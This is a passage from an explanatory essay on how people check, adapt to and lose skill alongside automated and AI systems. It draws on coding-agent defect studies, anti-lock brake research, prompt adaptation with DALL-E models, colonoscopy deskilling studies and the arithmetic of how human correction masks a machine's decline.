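| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more defects in other ways. Generic checks accounted for the most missed defects. People reran the supplied example, for instance, or asked the agent to "check" its code without specifying what to look for. In five cases people produced output that exposed the defect but did not see what it meant, much as the students using the flight simulator followed prompts that their gauges contradicted. The share who did some extra checking was almost the same in both rounds, at about 92% and 91%, but the share who recognised the defect rose from 31% to 54%, apparently because people checked more intelligently.

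A visible failure seemed to make people more alert, but perhaps only briefly. When the silent defect came in the next task, participants fixed 12 of 24 (50%). When one correct task came in between, they fixed 1 of 11 (9.1%). This would fit the idea that failures raise vigilance and successes lower it again, but the evidence is weak, and Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive. The 11 tasks came from only six people, who may have been weaker programmers. Even if we treat the tasks as independent, the 95% confidence interval for 1 out of 11 runs from below 1% to about 41%. The difference remained after adjusting for task difficulty, but overall, participants fixed about four in ten silent defects whether the visible failure came before or after them in the round.

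### Who caught the defects

Programming skill helped people fix silent defects. Beginners fixed 16.7% of them, intermediate programmers 39.1% and advanced programmers 57.1%. These percentages are rough because there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, but the pattern matches that of the radiologists. People who often delegated work to AI agents were not detectably better at finding an agent's mistakes than people who seldom did. As with other automation, people can use an agent daily without learning which of its outputs were wrong.

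Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. Some of this difference probably reflects more careful checking, but people who found a defect also needed time to fix it and test the code again. Participants also did not always catch more defects on the tasks that took them longer. They averaged 6.1 minutes on Billing and caught 9 of 12 defects, but averaged 8.7 minutes on a timetable task and caught 1 of 12. The timetable code merged two classes if one began exactly when the other ended, and testing would reveal this only if people thought of that case.

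Confidence was a very poor indicator of whether people had fixed the defect. In the first round, it averaged 4.30 when they fixed it and 4.12 when they missed it. Across the six tasks, average confidence stayed between 3.8 and 4.5, while the share of defects fixed ranged from 8% to 75%. Less experienced programmers were not correspondingly less confident. One explanation is that people based their confidence on whether the code looked plausible and the check passed, and a silent defect changes neither.

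### Activity and self-report as evidence of checking

By subtraction from the figures above, people did some extra checking in 37 of the 43 tasks where they missed the defect. A manager who looked only at a log of files opened, tests run and questions asked would therefore have seen signs of diligence in most of the failures. The log would not show whether a test could have exposed the error, and nobody can judge that without knowing the error. The agent also did some of the work. One participant had it write tests and then ran them, which can be useful only if the person understands what the tests leave out.

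Typing rate and cursor movement did not distinguish people who caught a defect from those who missed it, but the share of time without typing did. It was 62% when people fixed the defect and 43% when they did not, presumably because those who fixed it spent more time reading or thinking. However, people can also pause without checking anything. In interviews before the experiment, one person described scrolling through YouTube while an agent worked. Eye movements, heart rate and breathing were not reliable signs of checking.

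Asking people whether they checked also has problems. The pilots who shut down an engine on a single message later endorsed a rule against doing so, so in a survey they would have been counted as people who verify. The programmers' ratings of their own thoroughness were somewhat more informative, but only when compared with the same person's other ratings. The sixteen people who caught one silent defect and missed the other rated themselves an average of 0.93 points more thorough, on a five-point scale, for the one they caught. They gave the ratings afterwards, so finding the defect may have made the check feel thorough.

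People who rated their checking as more thorough did not reliably spend more time on it or run more tests than others. A clinician who reports checking drafts very thoroughly may therefore do no more than a colleague who reports checking them moderately. The experimenters could tell who had caught an error because they had planted it themselves. A clinic that looks only at its own activity logs and staff surveys has no list of known errors to compare against, so it could easily assume that its most confident reviewers are the most careful.

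## How users change their behaviour to suit a system

The doctors and programmers in those trials missed errors they were supposed to catch. People also learn what a system handles well and change what they give it, which is not a lapse of attention. A clinician who notices that the drafting tool mixes up doses might write every reply about medicines herself and use drafts only for questions about appointments and test results. Hospital staff who invent workarounds for awkward software adapt in much the same way.

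Suppose the tool gets 10% of its drafts about medicines wrong and 2% of its other drafts, and 40% of messages are about medicines. If the clinicians request a draft for every message, the machine error rate is 5.2%. If they stop requesting drafts about medicines, it falls to 2%, although the model hasn't changed. This adaptation is sensible and probably good for patients, but it makes the machine error rate depend partly on which drafts the clinicians request.

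### Anti-lock brakes in Munich taxis

Road safety researchers call such changes *behavioural adaptation*. *User Responses to Changes in Traffic Systems*, a 1991 book chapter by Leonard Evans, quotes a warning from as early as the late 1930s that drivers with better brakes would soon learn their new stopping distance and leave themselves no more margin than before.

Anti-lock brakes became the best-known test of this. They keep a car's wheels turning when the driver brakes hard, so the driver can still steer and usually stops sooner. One analysis of German crash records predicted that fitting them to every car would cut severe crashes by 10–15%, assuming people kept driving as before. Biehl, Aschenbrenner and Wurm tested that assumption in the 1980s by randomly assigning Munich taxi drivers to cars with or without anti-lock brakes. Random assignment matters because people who choose to buy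 a car with better brakes may drive differently anyway.

*Improved safety through improved technical measures*, a paper on the Munich project, describes a test of risk homeostasis theory, which holds that people accept a certain level of risk and adjust their behaviour to return to it, much as a thermostat returns a room to a set temperature. The theory predicts that better brakes will not reduce accidents in the long run, because they do not change how much risk drivers will accept. The accident data from 1981–83 fitted this prediction. Taxis with anti-lock brakes had fewer crashes of some types and more of others, with no overall difference. The researchers identified six ways drivers compensated. One was driving less attentively because they felt safer, so adaptation and complacency are not always easy to separate.

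Evans read the same result differently. The extra crashes were less severe than the ones the brakes prevented, so he concluded that the brakes did reduce harm, though by less than engineers expected. He described users' responses with a simple equation:

actual change in safety = (1 + *f*) × expected change

*f* measures the feedback from people's behaviour. If nobody responds, *f* is 0 and the measure has its full benefit. At −0.5 the response cancels half the benefit, at −1 it cancels all of it, and below −1 the measure makes things worse. In Munich, *f* was about −1 for the number of crashes but between −1 and 0 for the harm they did.

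Risk homeostasis would require *f* to be generally close to −1, and the studies Evans collected do not support that. He put *f* near 0 for seat belts. At the other extreme, a five-year comparison of 400 painted and 400 unpainted pedestrian crossings found that cars hit about twice as many pedestrians on the painted ones, relative to the number of people crossing. Evans also disliked the term "risk compensation" because it assumes an unproven explanation for the behaviour.

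### Do ordinary drivers adapt?

Even the change in the mix of crashes is weaker evidence of careless driving than it looks. Evans's *Antilock Brake Systems and Risk of Different Types of Crashes in Traffic* compared seven General Motors models from the last year without anti-lock brakes with the same models from the first year with them. On wet roads, cars with the brakes were about 32% less likely to run into the car in front and 30% more likely to be hit from behind. A car that stops sooner gives the driver behind less time to react, even if its own driver behaves as before.

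The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) looked more directly for adaptation, as a possible explanation for early crash data that linked anti-lock brakes to 24% fewer fatal multi-vehicle crashes on wet roads but 28% more fatal crashes in which a single car ran off the road. In *NHTSA Light Vehicle Antilock Brake System Research Program Task 7.1*, Mazzae, Garrott and colleagues (2001) measured the speed of passing cars from overpasses at four sites in Ohio and used number plates to identify which cars had anti-lock brakes. Those cars were slightly faster at each site, but the difference was not statistically significant. In a follow-up, NHTSA lent people instrumented cars for two months, one with anti-lock brakes and one without. The type of brakes had no significant effect on drivers' speed, following distance or any other measure.

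Mazzae and colleagues concluded that drivers do not adapt to anti-lock brakes in real driving. Their speed measurements seem too weak to support this, because people rarely need to brake hard on a divided highway in daylight. The Munich drivers, by contrast, appeared to become less cautious on snow and ice. The follow-up is stronger evidence, because it compared the same people with and without anti-lock brakes on their ordinary journeys. An analysis from 2000 also found that anti-lock brakes seemed to prevent run-off-road crashes, so there may have been less to explain than NHTSA first thought.

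The two sets of results could both be right if adaptation depends on how well people know the system. In a US telephone survey, 18% of drivers did not know whether their car had anti-lock brakes. Mazzae and colleagues also describe a test-track experiment by Smiley and Rochford with 80 drivers. Drivers who heard about the benefits of anti-lock brakes and practised hard braking with them drove faster afterwards, but those who only heard about the benefits did not drive significantly faster. Taxi drivers drive all day and get plenty of such practice. Clinicians who use a drafting tool many times a day are probably more like taxi drivers than ordinary motorists.

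Personality may matter too. *Are car safety systems associated with more speeding violations?* linked safety systems in Israeli cars to more speeding tickets, but only where there were also parking tickets, which the researchers took as a sign of a tendency to break rules. This is a correlation, and it may arise because rule-breakers buy different cars.

Drivers adapt to worse equipment as well as to better equipment, and adapting to worse equipment matters more for hidden decline. In an experiment by Evans and Herman, people in a stationary car judged the last moment at which they would cross in front of an oncoming car. The experimenters could limit the stationary car's acceleration, and they let people get used to it before each series of trials. The limit reduced the physical safety margin by 0.50 seconds, but people allowed an extra 0.37 seconds, which made up about three-quarters of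 the loss. A count of near misses at a junction would therefore show little sign that a car had lost acceleration, though its driver would be waiting longer to cross.

### Learning to prompt a better model

Users of a generative model adapt mainly by changing their prompts, the written instructions they give it. Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*, measured how much this adaptation contributes when a model improves. In December 2023 they ran an online experiment with a final sample of 1,893 people. It was preregistered, meaning they had published their hypotheses and planned analyses beforehand.

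Jahani and colleagues showed each participant a target image, such as a woman holding a basket of groceries, and gave them 25 minutes to recreate it by prompting an image model. Participants had to make at least ten attempts. They earned $4, plus another $8 if their best image was among the top 20%. The researchers randomly assigned them to one of three conditions without telling them which. Some used DALL-E 2, an OpenAI image model, and others used its successor, DALL-E 3. In the third condition, the language model GPT-4 silently rewrote each prompt before it went to DALL-E 3.

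The same prompt can produce images of varying quality, so the researchers generated ten images from each prompt, used a neural network to score each image's similarity to the target, and averaged the scores. People using DALL-E 3 without the deliberate rewriting scored 0.0164 higher than people using DALL-E 2, or about 0.19 standard deviations. Their prompts were also 24% longer, with much the same proportion of nouns and adjectives, so the extra words were probably description rather than padding.

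The researchers ran the recorded prompts from both groups through both models to separate the model's contribution from that of the users. This method, called replay, holds users' behaviour fixed while the model changes, so it can also help to evaluate other systems.

| Prompts written for | Model that ran them | Similarity to target, relative to the first row |
|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 2 | DALL-E 2 | 0 |
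| DALL-E 2 | DALL-E 3 | +0.0084 |
| DALL-E 3 | DALL-E 3 | +0.0164 |
| DALL-E 3 | DALL-E 2 | +0.0020 (not significant) |

Running the old prompts on DALL-E 3 produced 51% of the total gain, which the researchers call the model effect. The other 49% came from the different prompts people wrote when they had DALL-E 3. A company that tested DALL-E 3 only on its old prompts would therefore have found about half the improvement its users could get.

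The 49% estimate is imprecise. It depends on comparing different people, and the reported p-value of 0.024 implies a 95% confidence interval for the prompting effect of roughly 0.001 to 0.015. The share was 45% with a different measure of similarity and 56% with standardised scores.

The Munich taxi drivers' adaptation used up some of the benefit of better brakes, while the adaptation of participants in this experiment roughly doubled the benefit of a better model, which would make *f* about +0.95 in Evans's equation. The incentives probably explain much of the difference. A driver can use better brakes to arrive sooner or to pay less attention. The participants had one goal and a minimum number of attempts, so they had little reason to reduce their effort. Someone writing prompts at work, with other things to do, might behave more like the taxi drivers.

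### How people learned

The participants adapted by trial and error. Scores dipped at the second attempt, apparently because many people wrote as though the model remembered their first prompt, even though they had been told in the instructions that it did not. From the third attempt, most people understood this and scores recovered. The gain from adaptation did not detectably depend on overall performance, so it was not confined to a few skilled prompters.

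People also adapted their prompts to chance results. When a prompt happened to produce a better image than it usually would, its writer tended to keep more of the prompt and make the next version longer. Nobody could tell from a single image whether the prompt was good or the result was lucky. Participants who often used generative AI did worse on average than those who seldom used it. The reason is unclear, but frequent use of AI agents had not detectably helped the programmers either.

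Automatic rewriting was a poor substitute for this learning. People whose prompts GPT-4 rewrote scored only 0.0069 above the DALL-E 2 group, so the rewriting erased 58% of the gain from DALL-E 3 (95% confidence interval 40% to 76%). GPT-4 often added details or changed the meaning, which is a serious problem when the task is to match a particular picture. Rewriting might do less harm, or even help, when someone just wants an attractive picture. OpenAI did not allow the researchers to turn the rewriting off for the comparison group, so they added a hidden instruction asking GPT-4 to leave prompts alone. It still altered 59% of them, though less heavily, so the full loss from rewriting may be higher than 58%.

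### Evidence from newer models

The experiment used image models from 2023 or earlier, and no one seems to have directly replicated it with newer ones. The closest recent studies deal with text. *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026) uses chat logs from 246 people who moved from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. The amount each person varied their wording changed significantly at the switch, perhaps because they had started experimenting again. However, they chose to try the new model, and a change in wording does not show that they got better answers.

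Whether older prompting techniques still work seems to depend on the model. In *Aging of Prompt Engineering Techniques Across LLM Versions*, Rudyk and Oertel (2026) tested five techniques on three pairs of older and newer models. Techniques such as supplying worked examples or asking for step-by-step reasoning helped GPT-4o less than they had helped GPT-3.5 Turbo, and sometimes made its results worse. But a newer Qwen model still benefited substantially from worked examples. A user who learned these techniques on GPT-3.5 Turbo would have to stop using some of them with GPT-4o.

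Adapting sometimes brings little benefit. *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (2026) describes a switch from Claude 3 Haiku to another company's model, Nova 2 Lite. Neither manual nor automatic changes produced a prompt that worked clearly better on Nova than the one tuned for Haiku. The test adjusted a fixed prompt inside a product, whereas Jahani's participants could react to each image they saw. Still, the result is a good reason not to assume that users' adaptation accounts for half the gain from every upgrade.

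### The formula, run in reverse

Jahani and colleagues also give a simple mathematical model of why users adapt. The quality of the output is

*Q* = 1 − exp(−*θsx*)

where *θ* is the capacity of the AI model, *s* is the user's skill and *x* is the effort the user puts into prompts. Quality approaches 1 as effort increases, but each extra unit of effort adds less. A unit of effort costs *k*, and the user chooses the effort that makes *Q* − *kx* as large as possible. At that point one more unit would add exactly *k* to quality, so *θs* exp(−*θsx*) = *k*. Solving for *x* gives the optimal effort:

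*x*\* = ln(*θs*/*k*) / (*θs*)

The quality at that effort is 1 − *k*/(*θs*). The solution assumes that *θs* is greater than *k*, since otherwise no effort is worthwhile.

Jahani and colleagues apply this only to upgrades. The calculation below, which is not theirs, applies it to a decline. It sets the user's skill at 1 and halves the AI model's capacity from 0.8 to 0.4, for three costs of effort.

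| Unit cost of effort | Effort before | Effort after | Quality before | Quality after | Quality after if effort had not changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 5.5 | 9.2 | 0.988 | 0.975 | 0.888 |
| 0.2 | 1.7 | 1.7 | 0.750 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 0.3 | 1.2 | 0.7 | 0.625 | 0.250 | 0.388 |

When effort is easy, the user works 68% harder. Quality hardly falls because the extra work offsets about 87% of the drop that would otherwise have appeared. The user is still clearly worse off, but about three-quarters of the loss is extra effort, which a record of quality leaves out. Counting the remaining flaws would make the decline easier to see, because the gap between actual and perfect quality doubles from 0.0125 to 0.025.

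The decline is obvious when the unit cost of effort is high. At a cost of 0.2, the user works exactly as hard as before. At 0.3, the user makes less effort, so quality falls further than it would have without adaptation. A decline is therefore most likely to stay hidden where corrections are quick and users care about the result.

Jahani and colleagues write that optimal effort rises with the model's capacity, but their formula gives this result only when *θs* is below about 2.7*k*, where the user settles for a quality below 0.63. Above that point, a better model leads to less effort. Their appendix contains the same condition, because its expression for the prompting effect includes the factor 1 − ln(*θs*/*k*), which turns negative once *θs* exceeds about 2.7*k*. Yet the appendix also assumes that effort is almost no burden to the user, which makes the factor negative.

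When extra effort is little burden, the formula predicts that people with a better model will make less effort, like drivers with better brakes. The participants instead wrote longer prompts for the better model. This may be because the formula treats effort as a single quantity, while the content of the prompt also matters. A detailed description is worth writing only if the model can use the detail. If so, people whose model got worse might write less, and the first row of the table would be wrong for them.

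The experiment came closest to a real downgrade when prompts written for DALL-E 3 were replayed on DALL-E 2. Similarity fell by about 0.014. People who had written their prompts for DALL-E 2 from the start did no better, which suggests that rewriting the prompts would have recovered, and so hidden, very little of the decline.

But the experiment averaged over each person's first ten prompts, while people outside the experiment can keep trying until they get an image they like. If the share of a model's images that are usable falls from half to a quarter, a user needs four attempts on average instead of two, but the image they finally choose may be just as good as before.

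## Loss of skill while the machine is working

People who adapt to a system also get less practice at whatever it does for them. A clinician who lets software summarise every long medical record may become slower and less accurate at reading records herself, much as Bainbridge's operators lost their manual skills through years of monitoring. Unlike a complacent person, who could find an error if they looked, someone who has lost the skill may look carefully and still miss it. Both problems lower the catch rate, so counting missed errors can't distinguish them.

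Good joint results from a person and a machine can hide the person's loss of skill. Suppose a radiologist reads each scan with software that marks suspicious spots but misses 10% of lesions. At first she can find 70% of lesions unaided, including 70% of those the software misses. After long reliance on the software, she can find only 50%.

| | Software misses | Radiologist finds | Missed by both | Missed with the software off |
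|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 10% | 70% | 3% | 30% |
| After skill loss | 10% | 50% | 5% | 50% |
| After skill loss and a software upgrade | 6% | 50% | 3% | 50% |

At a clinic that sees 200 lesions a year, the skill loss means ten missed lesions instead of six. A difference that small could easily be chance, and many misses are discovered late or never. The upgrade then returns the joint result to its original level, although the radiologist's own skill has not recovered. Her decline becomes obvious only when the software fails or the clinic switches it off.

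### The Polish colonoscopy study

Colonoscopy is well suited to studying skill loss because doctors already measure their performance. The doctor passes a camera through the bowel and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Higher rates are associated with fewer later cancers. AI systems analyse the video live and mark possible growths on the screen.

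*AI-assisted colonoscopy linked to higher adenoma detection* (GI & Hepatology News, 2026) describes an analysis of US health records in which AI assistance was associated with higher adenoma detection and with nearly half the earlier rate of interval cancers (cancers that appear between examinations). The result is encouraging for doctors working with the software, but it does not show how well they would do without it.

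*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examines whether endoscopists become less skilled at working without AI after they start using it. Four Polish centres introduced an AI system in late 2021 as part of a trial, and from then on it switched on automatically on some days and stayed off on others. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the introduction with those in the three months after. They excluded the first 100 examinations at each centre after the introduction, to give doctors time to get used to the system. The 19 endoscopists had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had nearly 28 years' experience on average.

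| Period | AI | Examinations | Adenoma detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before introduction | None | 795 | 28.4% |
| After introduction | Off | 648 | 22.4% |
| After introduction | On | 734 | 25.3% |

Across the 1,443 examinations without AI, the detection rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for differences between patients, the odds of finding an adenoma were 0.69 times what they had been (0.53 to 0.89). The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, found per examination hardly changed (0.062 before and 0.063 after). Doctors may therefore have been missing mainly less dangerous growths, but advanced adenomas were too rare to support a firm conclusion about them.

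Detection with AI was no better than before the doctors had it, and possibly worse, but someone who looked only at the later period would conclude that AI raised detection by about three points. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that randomised trials may exaggerate the benefit of AI in the same way if the doctors in the comparison group have also been using it. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, replies that this is hard to support without checking each trial to see whether they had.

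The detection rate across all the later examinations was 24.0%, so the AI did not completely mask the fall, and a centre that tracked only its overall rate might also have noticed it. Either the loss of skill outweighed the help from the AI, or something else lowered detection on all days.

### Objections and replies

Poland also suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, suggested that busier or more tired doctors might miss more adenomas. The extra patients may also have had fewer adenomas. Either would lower detection both with and without AI, which fits the figures.

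Budzyń and colleagues accept that the change in caseload may have affected the result. They argue that the later group included more men (45% compared with 38%) and more people under sedation, both of which should have raised detection. But the later patients were also slightly younger, and age matters more than sex. Patients aged 60 or over had 3.6 times the odds of a detected adenoma, and the analysis adjusted for age only by dividing patients into those under 60 and those 60 or over. The reason for the examination was unknown for more than a third of patients. Zhou considers it likely that some differences between the groups remain uncorrected. She also notes that the study has no data on withdrawal time, which is how long the doctor spends inspecting the bowel while removing the scope. These data would help to show whether doctors were hurrying.

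The fall was also uneven. The detection rate of the five female endoscopists dropped from 37.5% to 22.4%, while that of the 14 men went from 25.2% to 22.4%, which could be chance. All four centres declined, and the two with the highest starting rates declined most. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this could be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high results to be followed by more ordinary ones. That may explain why the best centres declined most, but it less easily explains why all four declined.

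Osmani also doubted that doctors with decades of experience could lose a skill in three months, and thought they might have changed their habits instead. The researchers had chosen a short window to limit the effect of slow changes unrelated to AI, and argued that such experienced doctors would hardly change in that time. But that argument also makes a true loss of skill less likely. A change of habit seems more plausible. Budzyń and colleagues cite an experiment in which people's eyes moved less during colonoscopy when AI was in use. Someone used to waiting for the AI's marks might keep moving their eyes less when working without it.

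The researchers were more cautious in December 2025, when they replied to several letters, including one by van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), also titled *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. They described their work as hypothesis-generating and called for trials to test whether the effect is real.

### Contrary results from Japan and Norway

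Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, followed one Japanese centre from 2021 to 2023. Half of its examination rooms had AI, and endoscopists worked both with and without it, much as in the Polish study. Among 4,712 matched patients, detection without AI did not decline, and endoscopists who started with high detection rates seemed to improve. However, endoscopists may improve over three years for other reasons, which could mask some loss of skill.

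Doctors also found invasive cancer in 31 patients examined without AI but only 16 examined with it. In *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, Henry and East (2026) suggest that AI may distract doctors from serious growths by drawing attention to trivial ones. This would make the adenoma detection rate a doubtful measure of skill once AI is in use, because a doctor can raise it by finding more tiny growths. In their *Reply to Henry and East*, Okumura's group point out that the cancers averaged about 2 cm across, and think unmeasured differences between the patients are a more likely explanation. If so, the matching did not work very well.

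The main contrary result from 2026 comes from a Norwegian study by a group that included Yuichi Mori, who was the senior author of the Polish study. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers measured the share of examinations in which the doctor found at least one polyp (a growth of any kind) of 5 mm or more.

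| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group was significantly worse after the AI was removed than before it was introduced. For the experienced doctors, the odds ratio was 0.93 (95% confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). This interval excludes a fall as large as the Polish estimate of 0.69, but still allows a drop of about five percentage points. Three of the seven inexperienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase, and by then all seven had had well over a year to improve.

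The Norwegian and Polish results may both be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped, so Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any deskilling may be temporary. Their measure also leaves out polyps under 5 mm, which a less attentive doctor might be most likely to miss. And AI did not improve detection by the experienced Norwegians, who may not have relied on it much and so may have had little reason to lose skill. For *When AI Meets Expertise* (2026), Barkun, Von Renteln and colleagues interviewed 13 Canadian endoscopists. Early-career doctors relied on the AI most, while most late-career doctors found its false alarms distracting and stopped using it.

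Sánchez searched for direct evidence of skill loss, found only the Polish study, and rated it an early signal. The Japanese and Norwegian results had appeared by then, and they make lasting loss look less likely. The question is still open because none of the three studies randomly assigned doctors to work with or without AI for a period.

### Programmers learning a new library

Most of the endoscopists already had the skill being studied. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) tested whether people acquire a new skill when AI helps with the work. The study recruited 52 mostly junior software engineers who used Python regularly but did not know Trio, a library (a package of ready-made code) for programs that handle several tasks at once. The engineers had to build two features with Trio. Half were randomly assigned an AI assistant in a sidebar, which could write the correct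 code on request, while the others coded by hand. Everyone knew a quiz would follow, but the researchers encouraged them to work as fast as they could.

People with the assistant averaged 50% on the quiz, compared with 67% for those without it (p = 0.01). The gap was widest on debugging questions, which tested finding and explaining errors. The assistant saved only about two minutes on average, a difference that could be due to chance. The saving was small partly because some people spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant. Anthropic's *How AI assistance impacts the formation of coding skills* (2026), a summary of the trial, suggests that people who coded by hand learned more because they ran into more errors and had to resolve them.

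The researchers also watched screen recordings and sorted people by how they had used the assistant.

| Use of the assistant | People | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | Below 40% |
| Started with a few questions, then handed over all the coding | 4 | Below 40% |
| Relied on it to find and fix errors | 4 | Below 40% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions about the code | 2 | 65% or more |
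| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 65% or more |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65% or more |

The seven who asked only about concepts made many errors but were faster than every group except those who delegated everything. This suggests that people can use AI without giving up much learning or speed. But the participants chose their own ways of working, and the groups were very small. More skilled or more curious programmers may ask better questions. If so, telling someone who usually delegates to ask more questions would not necessarily help.

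The quiz came straight after the task, so the trial does not show whether the gap would last or whether people would catch up as they used the library more. The trial also tested a chat assistant, and Anthropic expects agents that do more of the coding to have a larger effect. The weakness in debugging matters most for the catch rate. In the earlier experiment with a coding agent, beginners fixed far fewer silent defects than advanced programmers, and people who learn by delegating may remain beginners for longer.

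### Losing a skill and never acquiring it

*Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* (Greengrass, 2026) uses *deskilling* for losing an ability someone already has and *never-skilling* for failing to develop it. It also describes *mis-skilling*, where people absorb the machine's mistakes into their own reasoning. The Polish study concerns possible deskilling, but that term doesn't fit the programmers because they had no knowledge of Trio to lose.

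An employer can detect deskilling by comparing people's unaided work with their own earlier unaided results. Someone who has always worked with AI has no such results, so the employer needs to compare their unaided work with that of people who learned without AI. Those people may become hard to find as AI spreads, and an improvement in the combined performance of workers and AI would not reveal the gap in unaided skill.

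However, learning with AI does not always leave people less skilled. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared six endoscopists, some trained with AI and some without. In their later independent work, covering 6,000 patients, those trained with AI had an adenoma detection rate 5.3 percentage points higher and spent 0.8 minutes longer on withdrawal. With only six doctors, the higher detection rate could easily reflect individual differences rather than training, but it is no sign of harm.

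These results may differ from the programmers' because the machine leaves the learner more to do. A mark on a screen directs a trainee to a growth, but the trainee still has to look at it and decide what it is, and so gets practice at recognising growths. An assistant that writes finished code can solve the problem for the programmer, who then gets no practice at solving it. No one has tested this explanation by comparing the two kinds of help on the same task.

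### Skills that may not be worth keeping

Losing some skills does little harm. Van de Sande and colleagues prefer the term *skill reallocation*, in which people practise one part of a task less because a reliable tool does it, and give more attention to other parts. An endoscopist with good AI might spend less effort scanning every frame and more on exposing the whole lining of the bowel and judging which growths matter. They compare this to the use of calculators and autopilots. They consider reallocation unsafe when institutions fail to preserve the abilities people need if the automation is absent, degraded or misleading. Their recommendations for preserving these abilities include regular practice with the AI off.

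Giving up a skill is therefore reasonable when the machine is always available and someone or something else can detect its errors. Remembering the exact punctuation of a programming language nearly meets both conditions, because programmers rarely work without tools that supply it and the computer rejects most mistakes. Understanding what a program should do doesn't meet the second condition, because defective code can run without an error message.

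How strictly the first condition applies depends on what happens when the system breaks down. Catherine Menon, a computer scientist also quoted by the Science Media Centre, warned that a cyberattack could suddenly leave doctors without AI they had come to depend on. If automation fails in flight, the pilot still has to land the plane, whereas a clinic might be able to postpone routine colonoscopies for a few days.

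The second condition is harder to meet in colonoscopy. The endoscopist is often the only person checking the screen, and an adenoma that both the endoscopist and the software miss stays in the patient. A second doctor could review the recording, but this wouldn't help much unless that doctor could still find adenomas without AI. Enough people must therefore keep the skill to check the machine's work, though not everyone needs to.

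The exchange also has to bring some benefit. Patients may be better off, even as doctors' unaided skill declines, if AI raises detection well above what doctors used to achieve alone. There are signs of such a gain in the US records but not in the Polish results.

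## How manual correction hides a decline in the machine

When people correct a machine's output, they can hide its decline, just as good software can hide a radiologist's loss of skill.

### The arithmetic of correction

Suppose the clinic's tool drafts 1,000 replies a month. If the machine error rate is *e*, then 1,000*e* drafts are wrong. Clinicians catch a share *c* of these, which leaves 1,000*e*(1 − *c*) wrong replies. Dividing by the number of drafts gives the residual error rate:

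*r* = *e*(1 − *c*)

At first, 50 drafts are wrong and clinicians correct 40 of them, so ten wrong replies reach patients. After a model update, the number of wrong drafts doubles to 100, but clinicians correct 90 of them. Ten wrong replies still reach patients, so the residual error rate stays at 1%.

For the result to stay flat, the catch rate had to rise from 80% to 90%. Clinicians may have started reading more closely because they kept finding errors, but a simpler possibility is that the new errors were easier to spot. If the 50 extra errors are all obvious, such as replies that use another patient's name, clinicians can catch all of them without reading more closely and still miss ten of the older, subtler kind. If the update instead adds 50 wrong doses that look plausible, as many as 60 wrong replies could go out. So how well correction hides a decline depends a lot on which errors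 the machine starts to make.

If the catch rate stays at 80%, the number of wrong replies doubles from 10 to 20, along with the machine's errors. The clinic could in principle see this decline, but the increase is small. If one wrong reply in ten leads to a complaint, the clinic would go from expecting one complaint a month to expecting two. Even without any decline, a clinic that expects one complaint a month will get two or more in about a quarter of months, so it could take a long time to notice the difference.

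### When correction reaches its limit

Staff have time for only a limited number of corrections. If each one takes four minutes and they can spare six hours a month, they can make at most 90.

| Wrong drafts | Corrected | Wrong replies sent | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 40 | 10 | 80% |
| 100 | 90 | 10 | 90% |
| 110 | 90 | 20 | 82% |
| 150 | 90 | 60 | 60% |
| 200 | 90 | 110 | 45% |

When the machine's errors rise by half, from 100 to 150, wrong replies increase sixfold because every error beyond the limit reaches a patient. A manager who saw this jump would probably look for something that had gone wrong that month, although the machine had declined just as much when its errors went from 50 to 100. The catch rate would also fall from 90% to 60%, which might look like carelessness, even though the clinicians were correcting as many drafts as before.

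Real limits are less sharp, because staff can work late, skip lunch or fix only the most dangerous errors. A clinic that refuses to send unchecked drafts would get a growing backlog instead of more wrong replies. Whatever form the limit takes, the clinic could make 50 more corrections at the start and none after the first decline, but its outcomes did not show this loss of spare capacity.

### Telling the machine's errors from the person's misses

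The error rate after human correction cannot show whether the machine or the person has changed. It is 1% if the machine gets 2% of drafts wrong and clinicians catch half of the errors, but also if the machine gets 20% wrong and clinicians catch 95%.

Counting corrections supplies the missing information. If *k* is the number of corrected errors as a share of all drafts, then *k* = *ec*, and so

*e* = *k* + *r*  and  *c* = *k* / (*k* + *r*)

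In the example, the machine error rate is 4% + 1% = 5% before the update and 9% + 1% = 10% after it.

The count of corrections is less useful without the residual error rate. A count of 90 does show that the machine made at least 90 errors, but not how many more clinicians missed. If the machine's errors rise from 50 to 100 and clinicians still catch 40, the count stays the same while the number of wrong replies sent out rises from 10 to 60.

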